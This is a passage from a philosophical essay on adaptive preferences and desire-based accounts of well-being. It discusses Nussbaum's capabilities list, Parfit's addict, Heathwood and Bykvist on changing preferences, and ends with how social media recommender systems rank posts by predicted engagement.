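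Near Mahabubnagar, in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met malnourished women whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They had not considered their conditions unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. They then began to demand better conditions. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, reports that women in the state also told Nussbaum they had seen nothing wrong with having no electricity, teachers or buses, because they had never known anything else.

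The women in these cases, which philosophers often group together, lacked different things. Vasanti already disliked being beaten, so both a hedonist and a desire theorist can say that the marriage harmed her. She lacked the idea that her husband was violating her rights. The women near Mahabubnagar did not know what was making them ill, and presumably wanted not to be ill. Jayamma knew the facts about her work and pay, so hers is the hardest case for someone who wants to explain the problem only in terms of what she wanted.

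### Nussbaum's argument for a list

Nussbaum first considers the view that people's existing desires should guide policy. On that view, a government has no reason to change Jayamma's pay until she objects to it. It also favours whatever arrangements people are used to, and many men and women are used to women having less.

The obvious solution is to ask what people would want if they were better informed. Nussbaum tests this against educational videos that showed women more of their options, made by SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women. We think these videos improved the women's preferences, but we would not think so if the videos had taught women never to go out, or that women exist to be beaten. Nussbaum concludes that we approve of the change because we already think self-respect and economic independence are good.

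A defender of informed desires could add further conditions, such as asking what a woman would want if she were free from fear and traditional hierarchy and had a sense of her own worth. Nussbaum thinks these conditions give better results, but only because they contain the values that the theory was supposed to derive from desires. Someone who thought hierarchy was good for women would choose different conditions.

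Nussbaum also doesn't think we can identify the troubling preferences by asking whether they adapted to circumstances. A child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird has adapted, and so has an adult who no longer hopes to be the best opera singer in the world. Both changes are sensible, even if they happened unconsciously, which Elster's account would treat as a problem. Nussbaum argues that to distinguish them from Jayamma's acceptance of lower pay, we need a view about what treatment people have a right to expect from others.

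The example of the videos is weaker than it looks, because a woman who thinks she exists to be beaten believes something false, and a theory of informed desires can disregard the desires that result. A better test would be a woman who knows all the relevant facts, fears nobody and still wants to stay at home all day. Nussbaum's argument depends on the intuition that something is missing from this woman's life, which many people would not share. A desire theorist can also defend the condition about fear without claiming that hierarchy is bad. Frightened people often hide or misjudge what they want, so removing the fear may just be a way of finding out. The requirement of a sense of one's own worth is harder to defend in this way.

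Nussbaum's alternative is a list of ten central capabilities:

1. living a life of normal length
2. bodily health
3. bodily integrity, which includes safety from assault
4. using the senses, imagination and thought
5. having emotional attachments
6. practical reason, the ability to form a conception of the good and plan one's life
7. affiliation, which includes living with others as an equal
8. living with concern for animals and nature
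9. play
10. control over one's environment, through political participation, property and work

Vasanti lacked bodily integrity, and the women near Mahabubnagar lacked bodily health. Jayamma lacked equal treatment at work, which Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes under both affiliation and control over one's environment. These descriptions are true regardless of what the women thought of their situations.

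Nussbaum hopes that people from many cultures will come to agree on her list of central capabilities after reflection, which would give it some support from people's desires. Begon points out that this risks being circular. People's agreement helps to justify the list only if their preferences are reliable, but Nussbaum counts a habituated preference as unreliable if it is for going without something on the list. Nussbaum can avoid the circle by saying that independent moral argument justifies the list and that agreement only confirms it, but then agreement adds little for anyone who rejects that argument.

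### Capability as the political goal

Nussbaum admits that many women, even today, do not pursue some of the things on her list. She responds that a government should aim to give people capabilities and let them decide whether to use them. A person fasting for religious reasons may be as undernourished as a person who is starving, but only the fasting person could choose to eat. On this view, a government has a duty to help the starving person but no reason to force the fasting person to eat.

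A capability in this sense requires more than a legal right. Nussbaum distinguishes an infant's undeveloped potential to read, the developed ability to read, and the full capability, which also requires books. Similarly, the law allowed Vasanti to leave her husband, but to have a real opportunity to leave, she also needed somewhere to live and a way to support herself. If she'd had all of that and stayed, Nussbaum's approach would not have required anyone to remove her.

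In her later work, Nussbaum presents the list of capabilities as a basis for constitutional guarantees that citizens can support even if they disagree about what makes a life good. The list sets out what a government must make available, whereas an objective-list account of well-being lets us compare how well two lives go. A hermit who has no interest in politics should still have the vote, and a government that took it away would wrong him even if his life went just as well without it. Conversely, someone with every capability on the list could still be miserable.

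We therefore can't infer that Jayamma was worse off just because she lacked a central capability. The comparative account of harm compares her well-being with the unequal pay to her well-being without it, and a list of guarantees measures neither. A hedonist could fill this gap by arguing that heavier work for less money made her life less pleasant, and an objective-list theorist could do so by arguing that equal standing is good for her in itself. Nussbaum sometimes seems to accept the second argument. As Terlazzo observes, she still describes the capabilities as valuable in themselves and as part of what makes a life fully human, which is a claim about the good life and not only about what governments owe people.

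### Khader's definition and her warning

Nussbaum never says exactly which preferences count as adaptive. Serene Khader offers a definition in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), for development workers who have to decide whether to take a preference at face value. On her account, a preference is suspect if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for basic flourishing, and we would expect her to change it in better conditions.

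Each part of the definition rules out some cases. A poor woman who loves the only music she has ever heard formed that taste with few options, but the taste does not prevent her from flourishing. A monk who chose to fast when he had plenty to eat did not form his preference under deprivation. And if a woman learns to read, earns her own money and still prefers to leave every decision to her husband, we were wrong to expect her preference to change.

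The last part of the definition also allows a judgment to be shown mistaken. The women near Mahabubnagar changed their minds after the government programme, which suggests that their earlier acceptance of dirty water was adaptive in Khader's sense. Jayamma's story includes no comparable change, so calling her acceptance adaptive means guessing what she would have thought if the kiln had treated her fairly.

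Khader warns against treating people with adaptive preferences as though they could not think or choose for themselves. A woman may eat too little because she has weighed her options carefully. If there isn't enough food and nothing she says will produce more, it can make sense for her to feed her children first, either because she cares more about them than about herself or because they will support her when she is old. Sen raises a related worry that writers on development may come to see women as "patients" rather than "agents".

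The reason a woman starves herself affects what would help her. If she does it because she thinks she deserves less, it may help to talk with her about what she deserves. If she does it because the household is short of food, she needs food, and a lecture on self-respect would be insulting.

### Whether the women preferred their situations

H. E. Baber, in *Adaptive Preferences* (2007), doubts that most of these women have adapted preferences at all. They are making the best of poor options, she argues, and would prefer better ones. Let E stand for equal pay at the kiln, U for unequal pay and N for having no job, and read ≻ as "she prefers". If nobody offers Jayamma E, then her decision to keep working shows only that

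U ≻ N

This is compatible with

E ≻ U ≻ N

and Baber would expect Jayamma to rank the three that way. Her silence is no evidence against this ranking, since complaining might have cost her the job and was unlikely to get her a raise. If Baber is right, a desire account can explain what was wrong with Jayamma's situation, because she was getting less of what she wanted than she would have got with equal pay. We wouldn't need a list of capabilities to reach that verdict.

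Baber's reading fits Vasanti's marriage well, since Vasanti never liked being beaten. It is also closer to Sen's view than it may seem. Sen says that people without hope may stop desiring things they still value. Baber would count their willingness to take those things, if offered, as a preference. Sen and Baber agree about what these people would choose and disagree mainly about whether to call that willingness a desire.

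The women near Mahabubnagar are harder for Baber to explain. They did not consider their water unhealthy, so they might have turned down a cleaner supply if it meant a longer walk. Baber could say that they would have wanted it if they had known that the dirty water was harming them. That is plausible, but it relies on an idealised desire, so she could no longer explain the harm entirely by the women's actual preferences.

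Some people would turn down the better option even if they understood it. Nussbaum mentions girls who think that only their brothers are owed an education. Suppose one of them is offered a free place at a school and turns it down, knowing what she would learn there. Baber can't say that this girl is missing something she prefers. Baber could say that the girl would regret her choice later, or accept that staying at home does not make her worse off. Nussbaum and Khader would want to know how the girl came to think that school was not for her.

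### Terlazzo's objection about respect

Terlazzo argues that a government can insult people even if it never forces them to use a capability. She thinks a state owes its citizens both primary recognition respect, which means letting them live by their own convictions, and secondary recognition respect, which means treating them as authorities on their own good. Nussbaum shows people primary respect by aiming at capability. But if a state officially declares that certain things make a life fully human, it tells citizens who disagree that they have misunderstood their own lives.

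Terlazzo objects to a state announcing a truth about what is valuable because, she argues, this divides citizens into those who are right about the good and those who are wrong. She does not object to every law that some citizens dislike. The Constitution gives each US state two senators, for example, and someone who thinks this is a bad arrangement can accept it as a rule for living together.

Terlazzo's most serious complaint concerns people who keep a preference after their circumstances improve. Nussbaum says that having a capability requires certain developed inner abilities. Terlazzo argues that for many items on Nussbaum's list, these must include the ability to see the thing as valuable. Someone whose upbringing taught her to think only of herself, for example, may not really be able to care about others, even with plenty of people around her. But if a person must value a capability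 to have it, nobody can have one and reject it.

Suppose two women both believe that girls should not go to school, but one went to school herself and the other never had the chance. Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum could treat the educated woman as an authority on her own good, because that woman formed her view with the opportunity available. If the other woman studied for years, thought hard about the question and kept her view, Nussbaum would still have to call it adaptive. She could lose the label only by changing her mind. Terlazzo finds this especially unfair because the woman has already suffered from being denied an education.

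A defender of Nussbaum could reject the step about valuing. Terlazzo acknowledges that Nussbaum never states it, but finds support for it in Nussbaum's remarks about emotional barriers. Someone who despises novels can still read one, so it seems a person can have at least some capabilities without valuing them. If the inner ability is only a skill, the woman who studied for years has the capability for education and can reject it with as much authority as anyone else. It is harder to defend Nussbaum's statement that habituated preferences against items on the list should not count in social choices, because she offers no similar rule for habituated preferences in favour of those items.

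Terlazzo suggests that a preference is adaptive if the person would be very unlikely to want to keep it after reflecting on it in better circumstances. A list like Nussbaum's could then help us spot bad circumstances without our having to say what everyone should value. This comes close to an idealised desire account, which Nussbaum rejected because she thought we need a theory of the good to say which circumstances are better. Terlazzo answers that better circumstances are those that let people work out what they want. This avoids ranking ways of life but still requires a view about which opportunities help people think freely.

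### Disabled people who say their lives go well

Elizabeth Barnes argues that Nussbaum's test would wrongly dismiss the preferences of many disabled people. According to Begon, Barnes reasons that the capability approach treats physical disability as the absence of a basic good such as health or bodily integrity, which implies that a disabled life is worse than an otherwise similar life without the disability. Many disabled people say that their lives go well and that they would not want to be different. On Nussbaum's approach, they prefer something worse and formed that preference with fewer options, so it looks adaptive and we may ignore it.

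Barnes instead thinks we should be suspicious when people come to accept wrongs that others have done to them, as a battered wife or a kidnap victim may. We have no similar reason to distrust people who like something about who they are. A gay man may be glad to be gay even if prejudice makes his life harder, and we shouldn't conclude that he is deceiving himself. Barnes thinks the same is true of someone who is glad to be deaf.

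Begon replies that many disabled people have the central capabilities, or would have them if others treated them fairly. The capability to use one's senses need not require all five. Barnes herself quotes Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, on the richness of a world built from touch. A deaf person may lack education or work because schools and employers make no provision for sign language, but that is an injustice, not a feature of deafness. Begon treats chronic pain and severe paralysis differently because she thinks they would take away central capabilities in any society. Her reply requires a generous reading of the list, and she accepts the implication that a society that removed all the unfair disadvantages of being deaf would not owe deaf people a cure.

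These arguments do not establish how far people's feelings adapt to disability. The psychologist Richard Lucas measured this in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), using yearly data on the same people from two national surveys. He followed 679 people in Germany for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 people in Britain for about three and a half years before and five years after. Their happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little.

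If people automatically became content with whatever happened to them, these scores should have recovered. They generally did not, so we have less reason to assume that a disabled person who reports doing well has merely got used to a bad situation. The averages also don't show that disabled people's lives must be worse because of their bodies, since losing a job, being in pain and facing prejudice could all lower someone's happiness, and these problems call for different remedies. The study concerns people who became disabled during the surveys, so it provides little evidence about those who have been disabled since birth.

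### Begon's two kinds of adaptive preference

Begon thinks critics and defenders of the capability approach have used "adaptive preference" in two senses. It can mean a preference that is a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it, or one that is a poor guide to what justice requires. She calls these well-being adaptive and justice adaptive preferences, and argues that a preference can be either without being the other.

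| Person and preference | Poor guide to the person's own good? | Poor guide to what justice requires? |
|---|---|---|
| A kidnap victim who wants to stay with the kidnapper | yes | yes |
| The fox who no longer wants the grapes | yes | no, since he has no right to them |
| A widow who puts her children's meals before her own | no | yes |
| A person who wants enough to eat | no | no |

Begon wants the distinction so that we can recognize the widow's full claim to food, despite her acceptance of hunger, without calling her irrational. To identify such preferences, Begon asks whether the person formed them without having had the central capabilities. Unlike Nussbaum, she does not require anyone to value the things on the list. A nun who chose poverty when she had other options can count as a reliable judge of whether material comforts matter, but a woman who has never had such comforts cannot.

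What justice requires also depends on what a society could provide. Begon compares the widows with people in the sixteenth century who were equally unhealthy and equally resigned to it. Better health might have benefited both groups, but she thinks only the widows had a right to it, because people in the twentieth century could reasonably expect more. Only the widows' acceptance of poor health was therefore a poor guide to what justice required.

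This answers Barnes's worry about insult better than it settles whether the widow is harmed. Begon says that a preference is a well-being adaptive preference when the person would be better off if she gave it up and got what she then wanted. The fox's preference meets this condition because he would be better off if he wanted the grapes and could reach them. But the widow, too, would be better off if she wanted proper meals and got them. Begon reaches a different verdict about the widow because she judges the widow's preference as a response to circumstances that are unlikely to change, but imagines the fox with the grapes in reach.

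Like the fox's indifference, the widow's preference may be the best one for her to have while she cannot get enough food, because it spares her frustration. But she is still worse off than she would be if her family had enough for everyone, on any account of well-being that counts her hunger, her illness or her wish to see her children grow up.

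## Parfit's addict and desires created in order to be satisfied

The fox and the widows came to want less, so fewer of their desires could be frustrated. Desire accounts also have trouble with the opposite change, in which someone gives a person a new desire along with everything needed to satisfy it.

The standard example comes from an appendix to Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit offers to inject someone who accepts a summative desire account with an addictive drug, and tells them it will make their life go better. From then on, they will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if it isn't satisfied within an hour. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful. Parfit will supply all the drug they need, so they can take their dose at once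 each morning and spend the rest of the day as they do now.

### Adding up the mornings

A summative account adds up satisfied desires by their strength and subtracts frustrated ones. If the morning desire has a strength of 10, the injections contribute

10 × 365 = 3,650

a year. Against this, you would rather not be an addict. Parfit expects this preference to be fairly weak, because the drug does so little to you. You might dislike the thought of being addicted to anything, and you would have to remember to carry supplies. If the preference has a strength of 4 and we count it afresh every day, it costs you 1,460 a year, which leaves you 2,190 ahead. The drug would harm you only if you minded being an addict more strongly than you craved the dose. A second drug with an equally strong evening craving would add another 3,650.

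Parfit finds it implausible that any of this benefits you, and thinks people who reject hedonism can agree with him. He also thinks the case resembles countless real ones, in which one way of living would satisfy more desires in total, but the person would prefer the other no matter which of the two they lived.

The summative account is more plausible when applied to people who want too little. Imagine Walter, a hospital night porter. At twenty-five he hoped to become a teacher, but he failed to get a place on a course and gradually lost interest. Now he wants his tea, a quiet shift and the radio, and he gets all three. If those desires have a combined strength of 3 each day, his yearly total is 1,095. As a teacher he would have wanted more, say with satisfied desires totalling 9 each day and frustrated desires totalling 3, for a net yearly total of 2,190. The account therefore implies that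 Walter is worse off as a porter, although none of his desires is frustrated.

It gives this verdict because it adds up amounts of satisfaction. If it instead measured the share of his desires that Walter satisfies, he would score 100% as a porter and 75% as a teacher. A desire theorist who revises the account to deal with the addict needs to keep the verdict on Walter.

### Preferences about a life as a whole

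Parfit's own solution is a global account, which counts only a person's preferences about their whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict and, once you were one, you would prefer to stop. On a global account only these preferences count, so the drug makes your life worse. Parfit leaves out each morning's desire for the drug because you already took those desires into account when you judged the addiction as a whole.

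Parfit supports this account with a second example. You could have either fifty years of great happiness, love and achievement, or an indefinitely long life that is always barely worth living. If we add up small daily satisfactions, the drab life eventually has the larger total. Parfit doesn't believe it would be better, and he would prefer the fifty years.

Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, defends adding up with an argument that moves from the first life to the second in small steps. Suppose each of the fifty excellent years is worth 100. A life twice as long, with each year 95% as good, would total 9,500 instead of 5,000, and most people would choose it. Repeating the trade gives 200 years worth about 90 each, which also looks like an improvement. After about ninety such trades, each year is worth about 1. If every trade makes the life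 better, the last life must be better than the first, so someone who still prefers the fifty years has to say which trade they would refuse.

Heathwood also finds it unclear which desires are global. A young person's hope of becoming a philosopher seems global, but it isn't about their whole life. If it counts because it concerns a part of their life, and considers that part as a whole, then your desire for this morning's injection may count too, since you can consider the injection as a whole. The account also has few desires to count when a person lives from day to day and has no preferences about their life as a whole.

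Even a clear global preference may not deserve priority over local desires. Heathwood imagines someone whose severe religious upbringing left them with an aversion to innocent pleasures that they regularly enjoy. They would do best to lose the aversion. If they can't, he thinks they should enjoy the pleasures and put up with the aversion. But a global account implies that the pleasures make this person's life worse as long as they still wish to live without them.

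A global account can imply that something is wrong even though Walter is content with his life as a whole. Parfit's method for choosing between *King Lear* and the party considers how Walter would have felt as a teacher as well as how he feels as a porter. If he is mildly glad to be a porter and would have been very glad to be a teacher, a global account also implies that teaching would have been better for him.

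### A drug that changes the global preference too

Parfit's drug doesn't change the addict's opinion of addiction. Suppose a stronger drug also makes people glad to be addicts. The invented numbers below represent how strongly you would favour each life as a whole, and a negative number means you would be against that life.

| | Your view of life without the drug | Your view of life with the drug |
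|---|---|---|
| Parfit's drug, if you refuse it | 5 | −3 |
| Parfit's drug, if you take it | 5 | 2 |
| Stronger drug, if you refuse it | 5 | −3 |
| Stronger drug, if you take it | 1 | 9 |

You would prefer to live without Parfit's drug whether or not you took it. In the case of the stronger drug, you would prefer whichever life you had, with it or without it. Parfit's *King Lear* method then compares 5 with 9, so the stronger drug makes your life better. A global account therefore counts against Parfit's drug, which leaves your judgment intact, and in favour of the stronger one, which alters it.

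Plant (2020), in *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?*, raises a related objection, which he calls automaximisation. He argues that a global desire account is the same as a life satisfaction theory, on which people are as well off as they judge themselves to be overall. If so, people can make their lives go as well as possible just by deciding that they do, and the stronger drug would cause them to decide this.

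The philosopher L. W. Sumner would count a person's satisfaction with their life only if they are well enough informed and nobody manipulated them into it. This excludes the case of the stronger drug. Plant grants that the restriction may be consistent with letting people decide what is good for them, but he doesn't think it removes the objection. A fully informed person whom nobody has manipulated could still decide one morning that their life is excellent. The restriction also makes the value of a preference depend on its history, so a global account would need something like the tests of autonomy that Elster and Colburn proposed.

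### Cravings for things that don't appeal

Another approach still adds up desires but leaves out the addict's craving. The simplest rule would ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this rule because it implies that agony isn't bad for the person suffering it. On his view, an experience is painful only if the person having it wants it to stop. Someone in agony would prefer not to have that desire, since without it they wouldn't be in pain, so the rule would ignore it.

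A variant counts only the desires that people want to have. Heathwood objects that life can still go well for people who never think about their desires, and for animals, which can't.

He finds more promise in the distinction between being drawn to something and being disposed to go after it. The psychologist Kent Berridge has argued that people can want things without liking them, and that this helps explain addiction. As Parfit describes the injection, nothing about it appeals to the addict. If only appealing things count, the morning injections add nothing, and the addict is 1,460 a year worse off because of the standing wish not to be an addict. Walter's scores don't change, because his tea and radio appeal to him and teaching would have too.

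In the later essay, Heathwood doubts that Parfit's case is possible. The addict strongly wants the injection, knows when it is happening and still wants it while it happens, yet supposedly gets no pleasure from it. This is hard to imagine, and it conflicts with Parfit's own theory of pleasure, on which any experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. If the injection is pleasant, injecting you resembles introducing you to coffee, which you come to crave every morning and can always get. Heathwood thinks the word "addiction" misleads us because psychologists reserve it for habits that cause distress or harm.

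Together, these replies leave Parfit's example with little force against summative accounts. If the injection doesn't appeal to the addict, a desire theorist can ignore the craving, and if it does, the addict has acquired a harmless pleasure. Some people will still feel that a friend who introduces you to coffee does more for you than Parfit does by addicting you to his drug. They may think coffee is worth liking and the injection isn't, which is a reason to prefer an objective list. Or they may object that Parfit acts without your consent, which would wrong you even if you benefited.

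### What an informed person would want

Many desire theorists would ask what the addict would want if fully informed. Full information wouldn't remove the craving, because the addict already knows what the drug does and still wakes up wanting it.

Idealised accounts have a further difficulty, which Heathwood explains with an example from James Griffin. Griffin would like caviar if he were informed enough to appreciate it, but he doesn't like it now, so giving him some wouldn't benefit him. The usual solution is to treat an informed version of a person as an adviser, and ask what the adviser would want for the actual, uninformed person. Your adviser would presumably want you to refuse Parfit's offer but, if you had already accepted it, would want you to take your dose every morning, since missing it would hurt. Both answers seem right. But an adviser might despise your ignorance and wish you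 ill. If we stipulate that the adviser wants what is good for you, we have used the idea we were trying to define.

Hawkins (2008), in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, argues that some people's values need correcting as well as their beliefs, and that this is hard to do while treating them as the authority on their own good. She uses "horizon" to mean the limits on what a person can see or appreciate about their own life. Celie, in Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*, stays for years with a husband who beats her and tells her she is stupid and ugly. She knows that women can leave their husbands, but she may not know how capable she is. Hawkins thinks Celie could have full information, including about her own abilities, and still fail to value her options properly.

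Her clearest case develops a figure from Sen, the dominated housewife. She eats what the men leave, is often ill, tired and sad, and believes that a wife should be subservient. Suppose she learns exactly how much healthier and more pleasant her life would be if she left her community. If her belief in subservience depended on thinking that women are less intelligent than men, the facts might change her mind. But her belief in subservience may not depend on any factual belief. She might then see that she can't be both subservient and comfortable, and decide to give up comfort.

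Sumner would reply that such values count only if they are really the woman's own. Under a test Hawkins takes from John Christman, a value is not a person's own if she would have resisted acquiring it had she paid attention to how it was happening. Some people would have resisted. In Deepa Mehta's film *Water*, a Hindu widow living in enforced poverty sees her values differently after hearing that the rules for widows exist to save families money. But Hawkins imagines that the housewife had loving parents whom she trusted, and who sent her to a school that taught subservience every day. She might have paid close attention to her education and seen nothing to resist.

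Walter's case is easier in one way, since he once wanted to teach and might want to again if he knew how much he would enjoy it. If he knew this and still preferred portering, then on an idealised account we would have no reason to think he was missing anything. The housewife's case is harder because she still wants health and company but ranks them below obedience. On an idealised account, the frustration of those wants can count against her present life. But the theorist can't show that they matter more than her obedience without deciding in advance that an ideal judge would value obedience less than she does.

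### Good in itself and good all things considered

Heathwood defends actual desires without idealising them. He says that eating cherry pie is good in itself for a man who wants it but is allergic to cherries, though bad for him all things considered. This distinction deals with most real addictions, which deprive people of sleep, money and friends that they also want. That doesn't help with Parfit's addict, because Parfit's example removes nearly all of these losses. The distinction can only help us describe that case accurately. If satisfying the craving is good in itself, then the addiction is good for the addict all things considered, unless the addict hates it enough.

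Walter's contentment can also be good in itself and still leave him worse off overall. Each quiet shift gives him something he wants. But if being content stops him from applying again for the teaching course, it may prevent more satisfaction than it gives him. We can show this without finding any fault with the contentment, but we need to know what would have happened if he had applied.

### Whether satisfying a new desire adds anything

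The philosopher Christoph Fehige denies that people gain from acquiring a new desire and having it satisfied. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he imagines that we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate now has a satisfied desire, but it is hard to see what good we have done her. Fehige concludes that having a satisfied desire is no better than having no desire, and that only frustrated desires affect a person's welfare, by lowering it.

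On Fehige's scoring, the injections add 0 and the unwanted addiction still subtracts 1,460 a year, so the drug harms you. This explains what seems wrong with Parfit's offer without appealing to whole lives or to what you would want if informed. But Walter, with no frustrated desires, now scores 0, which is the highest score anyone can get. As a teacher, he would have had 3 points of frustrated desire every day and scored −1,095. Fehige's view therefore implies that losing interest in teaching left Walter better off than succeeding at it would have. It also implies that a person with no desires is doing as well as anyone could.

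Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, makes a narrower change. He counts something as good for a person only if they have a positive attitude towards it. Suppose instead that wanting something just means preferring it to its absence. Then you want not to have a headache, your life improves whenever that want is satisfied, and you could improve it further by creating more such wants in order to satisfy them. Bykvist replies that most people dislike having a headache but feel neutral about not having one, so on his view not having one isn't good for them.

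The morning craving looks a lot like the headache. If you ignore it, it becomes painful, and if you satisfy it, you are back where you would have been without it. On this view, you gain nothing from the injections, while Walter would still gain from a job he loved. However, Bykvist leaves open whether a positive attitude to something consists in being motivated to get it, being glad to have it or seeing it in a good light. The addict is certainly motivated, so to exclude the injections we would need to require gladness or something similar, which brings us back to Heathwood's point about appeal.

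Bykvist's and Heathwood's restrictions both allow a created desire to count if the person then really likes what she desires. If Kate's pill made her delight in the red tree every time she walked past it, both views would count the tree as good for her. Hedonists would agree, because she enjoys the tree. Larger changes to a person's desires are harder to assess.

### Which self decides

Heathwood's example of a larger change is the Brand-New Life. An eccentric billionaire offers to move you to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you don't want to meet and a career that doesn't interest you. You could never go back to your old life or see your family again. But you would also get a pill that gradually makes you want all of this and stop missing what you left. Your present life is fine but has some disappointments, and the new one would satisfy far more of the desires you would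 have while living it.

Suppose that if you stayed in your old life, you would rate it 6 and the new one −5, and if you went to the new life, you would rate the old one 1 and the new one 9. If your actual preferences determine which life is better for you, the old life is better if you stay and the new one is better if you go. Bykvist objects that you couldn't use this standard to choose, because you would need to know what you were going to do before you could work out what was best.

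Heathwood and Bykvist both judge each life by the attitudes the person would have while living it. On their view, the comparison is between 6 and 9, so the Brand-New Life is better for you. Heathwood accepts this but says he would still turn the offer down. He doesn't think refusing would be irrational, because a person can have reasons to choose something other than what is best for them.

This method can overrule even a preference that never changes. The numbers below are Bykvist's, applied to a drug that makes a person rate every life more highly, including the one she gave up.

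| | Her view of life without the drug | Her view of life with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| If she refuses it | 0 | −2 |
| If she takes it | 8 | 6 |

She prefers life without the drug in both rows, which suggests that life without it is better for her. Yet she would be indifferent to that life while living it, and would favour life with the drug if she were living that one. Bykvist concludes that we should compare 0 with 6 and ignore her preference between the two lives. If he is right, Parfit can't show that addiction harms you just by pointing out that you would always prefer to be without it.

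Someone might defend the earlier preference by saying that people often want things for their future selves whether or not they will still want them. Bykvist wants to be honest later in life, even if by then he has become dishonest and stopped caring. Other desires lapse when the person loses interest. In Heathwood's example, you planned to go skydiving on your fortieth birthday, but it would be silly to go if the idea now horrified you. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, rejects arguments that use a patient's past desires to show that dying would now be best for them. Designers of AI systems that change what users want face a formal version of the same problem about earlier and later desires.

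Terlazzo argues that we don't have to choose between the two standpoints. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), she considers experiences that transform what a person cares about. After such a change, what they have adapted to can be better for them than the alternatives would now be. It can still be objectionable from the earlier standpoint, because a different transformation would have been better for the person they were then. She thinks this holds on subjective, objective and mixed accounts of well-being.

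Walter's case shows how both judgments can be true. At fifty, he might get 7 from portering and only 2 from teaching, which would make him nervous and bored. At twenty-five, he could have become either a contented porter with a life worth 7 or an enthusiastic teacher with a life worth 10. Moving him into a classroom now would harm him compared with staying a porter, and losing the chance to become a teacher harmed him compared with the life he could have had. Together, these judgments support leaving Walter where he is while offering more places to people of twenty-five.

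Walter may say he is glad things turned out as they did. Elizabeth Harman, in a 2009 paper on "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning, explains why such gladness can be reasonable without showing that the person chose well. A teenager who has a baby now, when she could wait and give a later child a better start, will probably come to love her child and be glad she didn't wait, because otherwise this child would never have existed. Her love makes it reasonable for her to prefer what happened, but it doesn't show that having a baby so young was the better choice. Similarly, Walter may be glad he became a porter because of the friends he made on the night shift, but as a teacher he would have made other friends and been glad of them.

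The user of the stronger drug has an even weaker case than Harman's teenager. The teenager is glad because of someone she loves, whereas the addict is glad because the drug causes gladness. A desire theorist who judges each life by the desires the person has in that life may still have to count the addict's gladness, but it is not independent evidence that taking the drug was a good idea.

### Whether adaptation matters at all

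Dale Dorsey argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017) that the fact that a preference is adaptive doesn't itself explain what is wrong with satisfying it, and that if satisfying it does a person little good, we should look for the explanation elsewhere.

Parfit's addict supports him, since the craving is a problem for desire accounts even though it isn't a response to limited options. We can also test the claim by imagining that Walter has a colleague, Leonard, who wants the same things from the job and enjoys it just as much. Unlike Walter, Leonard got a place on the course, taught for a year, disliked it and came back. If we think only Walter lost something, even though portering satisfies both men equally, the reason is that teaching would have suited Walter and didn't suit Leonard. Walter would have lost just as much if he had never wanted to teach but would have loved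 it once he tried.

People who put autonomy on an objective list can resist this conclusion, as they can in the case of the two clerks who liked their quiet jobs. Someone with Sumner's view could also discount Walter's satisfaction if he didn't form it autonomously.

Even if Dorsey is right, the history can be useful evidence. Walter stopped wanting to teach soon after the course turned him down, and he had never taught a class. That makes it more likely that he would have enjoyed teaching than if he had tried it and lost interest, as Leonard did.

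## Social media feeds that people use more than they endorse

Parfit could stipulate what his addict wanted, but a company that runs a social media feed has to infer what its users want, mostly from what they click on and how long they watch. Many users say they spend more time on the feed than they would like. If they mean it, the company may be giving them less of what they want even as it gives them more of what they choose.

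### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system is software that picks which items to show each person from a very large set. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, describes how one works on a typical social media platform. The system removes posts that break the platform's rules, then narrows the rest, perhaps millions of posts, to about 500 that might interest the user. It scores and sorts those, then adjusts the order so that, for example, the top posts don't all come from one account.

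The score depends mainly on predictions about what the user will do, which the system bases on how similar users have responded to similar posts. In a simplified formula that Brown takes from Luke Thorburn and two colleagues, with P for probability,

score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − penalties

The penalties apply to posts that are likely to be clickbait, low-quality news or the work of fake accounts. Suppose Joan's app can show her either her cousin's holiday photos or a video of strangers arguing. The probabilities below are invented, and viewing time is in minutes.

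| | Like | Comment | Share | Viewing time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cousin's photos | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Strangers arguing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 | 5.2 |

Joan is four times as likely to like the photos, but the argument goes to the top of her feed. It would stay there even with a 10% chance of being clickbait, which would lower its score by 1 point. Real systems use more predictions. In April 2023, Twitter's used ten, including whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

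Ranking posts this way is a form of engagement optimisation, which means designing or training a product to increase use. It can also seem to serve users if we assume that people choose what they prefer, an assumption economists call revealed preference. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) describe the usual defence of recommenders, which is that they make people better off by estimating and satisfying their preferences. They argue that this defence does not give recommenders a coherent justification.

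Sen attacked revealed preference in the 1970s, and Brown applies his objection to feeds. Someone who sees a smoker light up can't tell whether he is enjoying a reward or ashamed of having bought another pack. Similarly, if Joan stops on a video for twelve seconds, she may enjoy videos like it, or she may think they are a waste of time and have stopped because it was eye-catching. She may have hated it, or she may not have been watching because her brother was talking to her. A system that records only the twelve seconds will show her more such videos in every case.

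### The impulsive self and the reflective self

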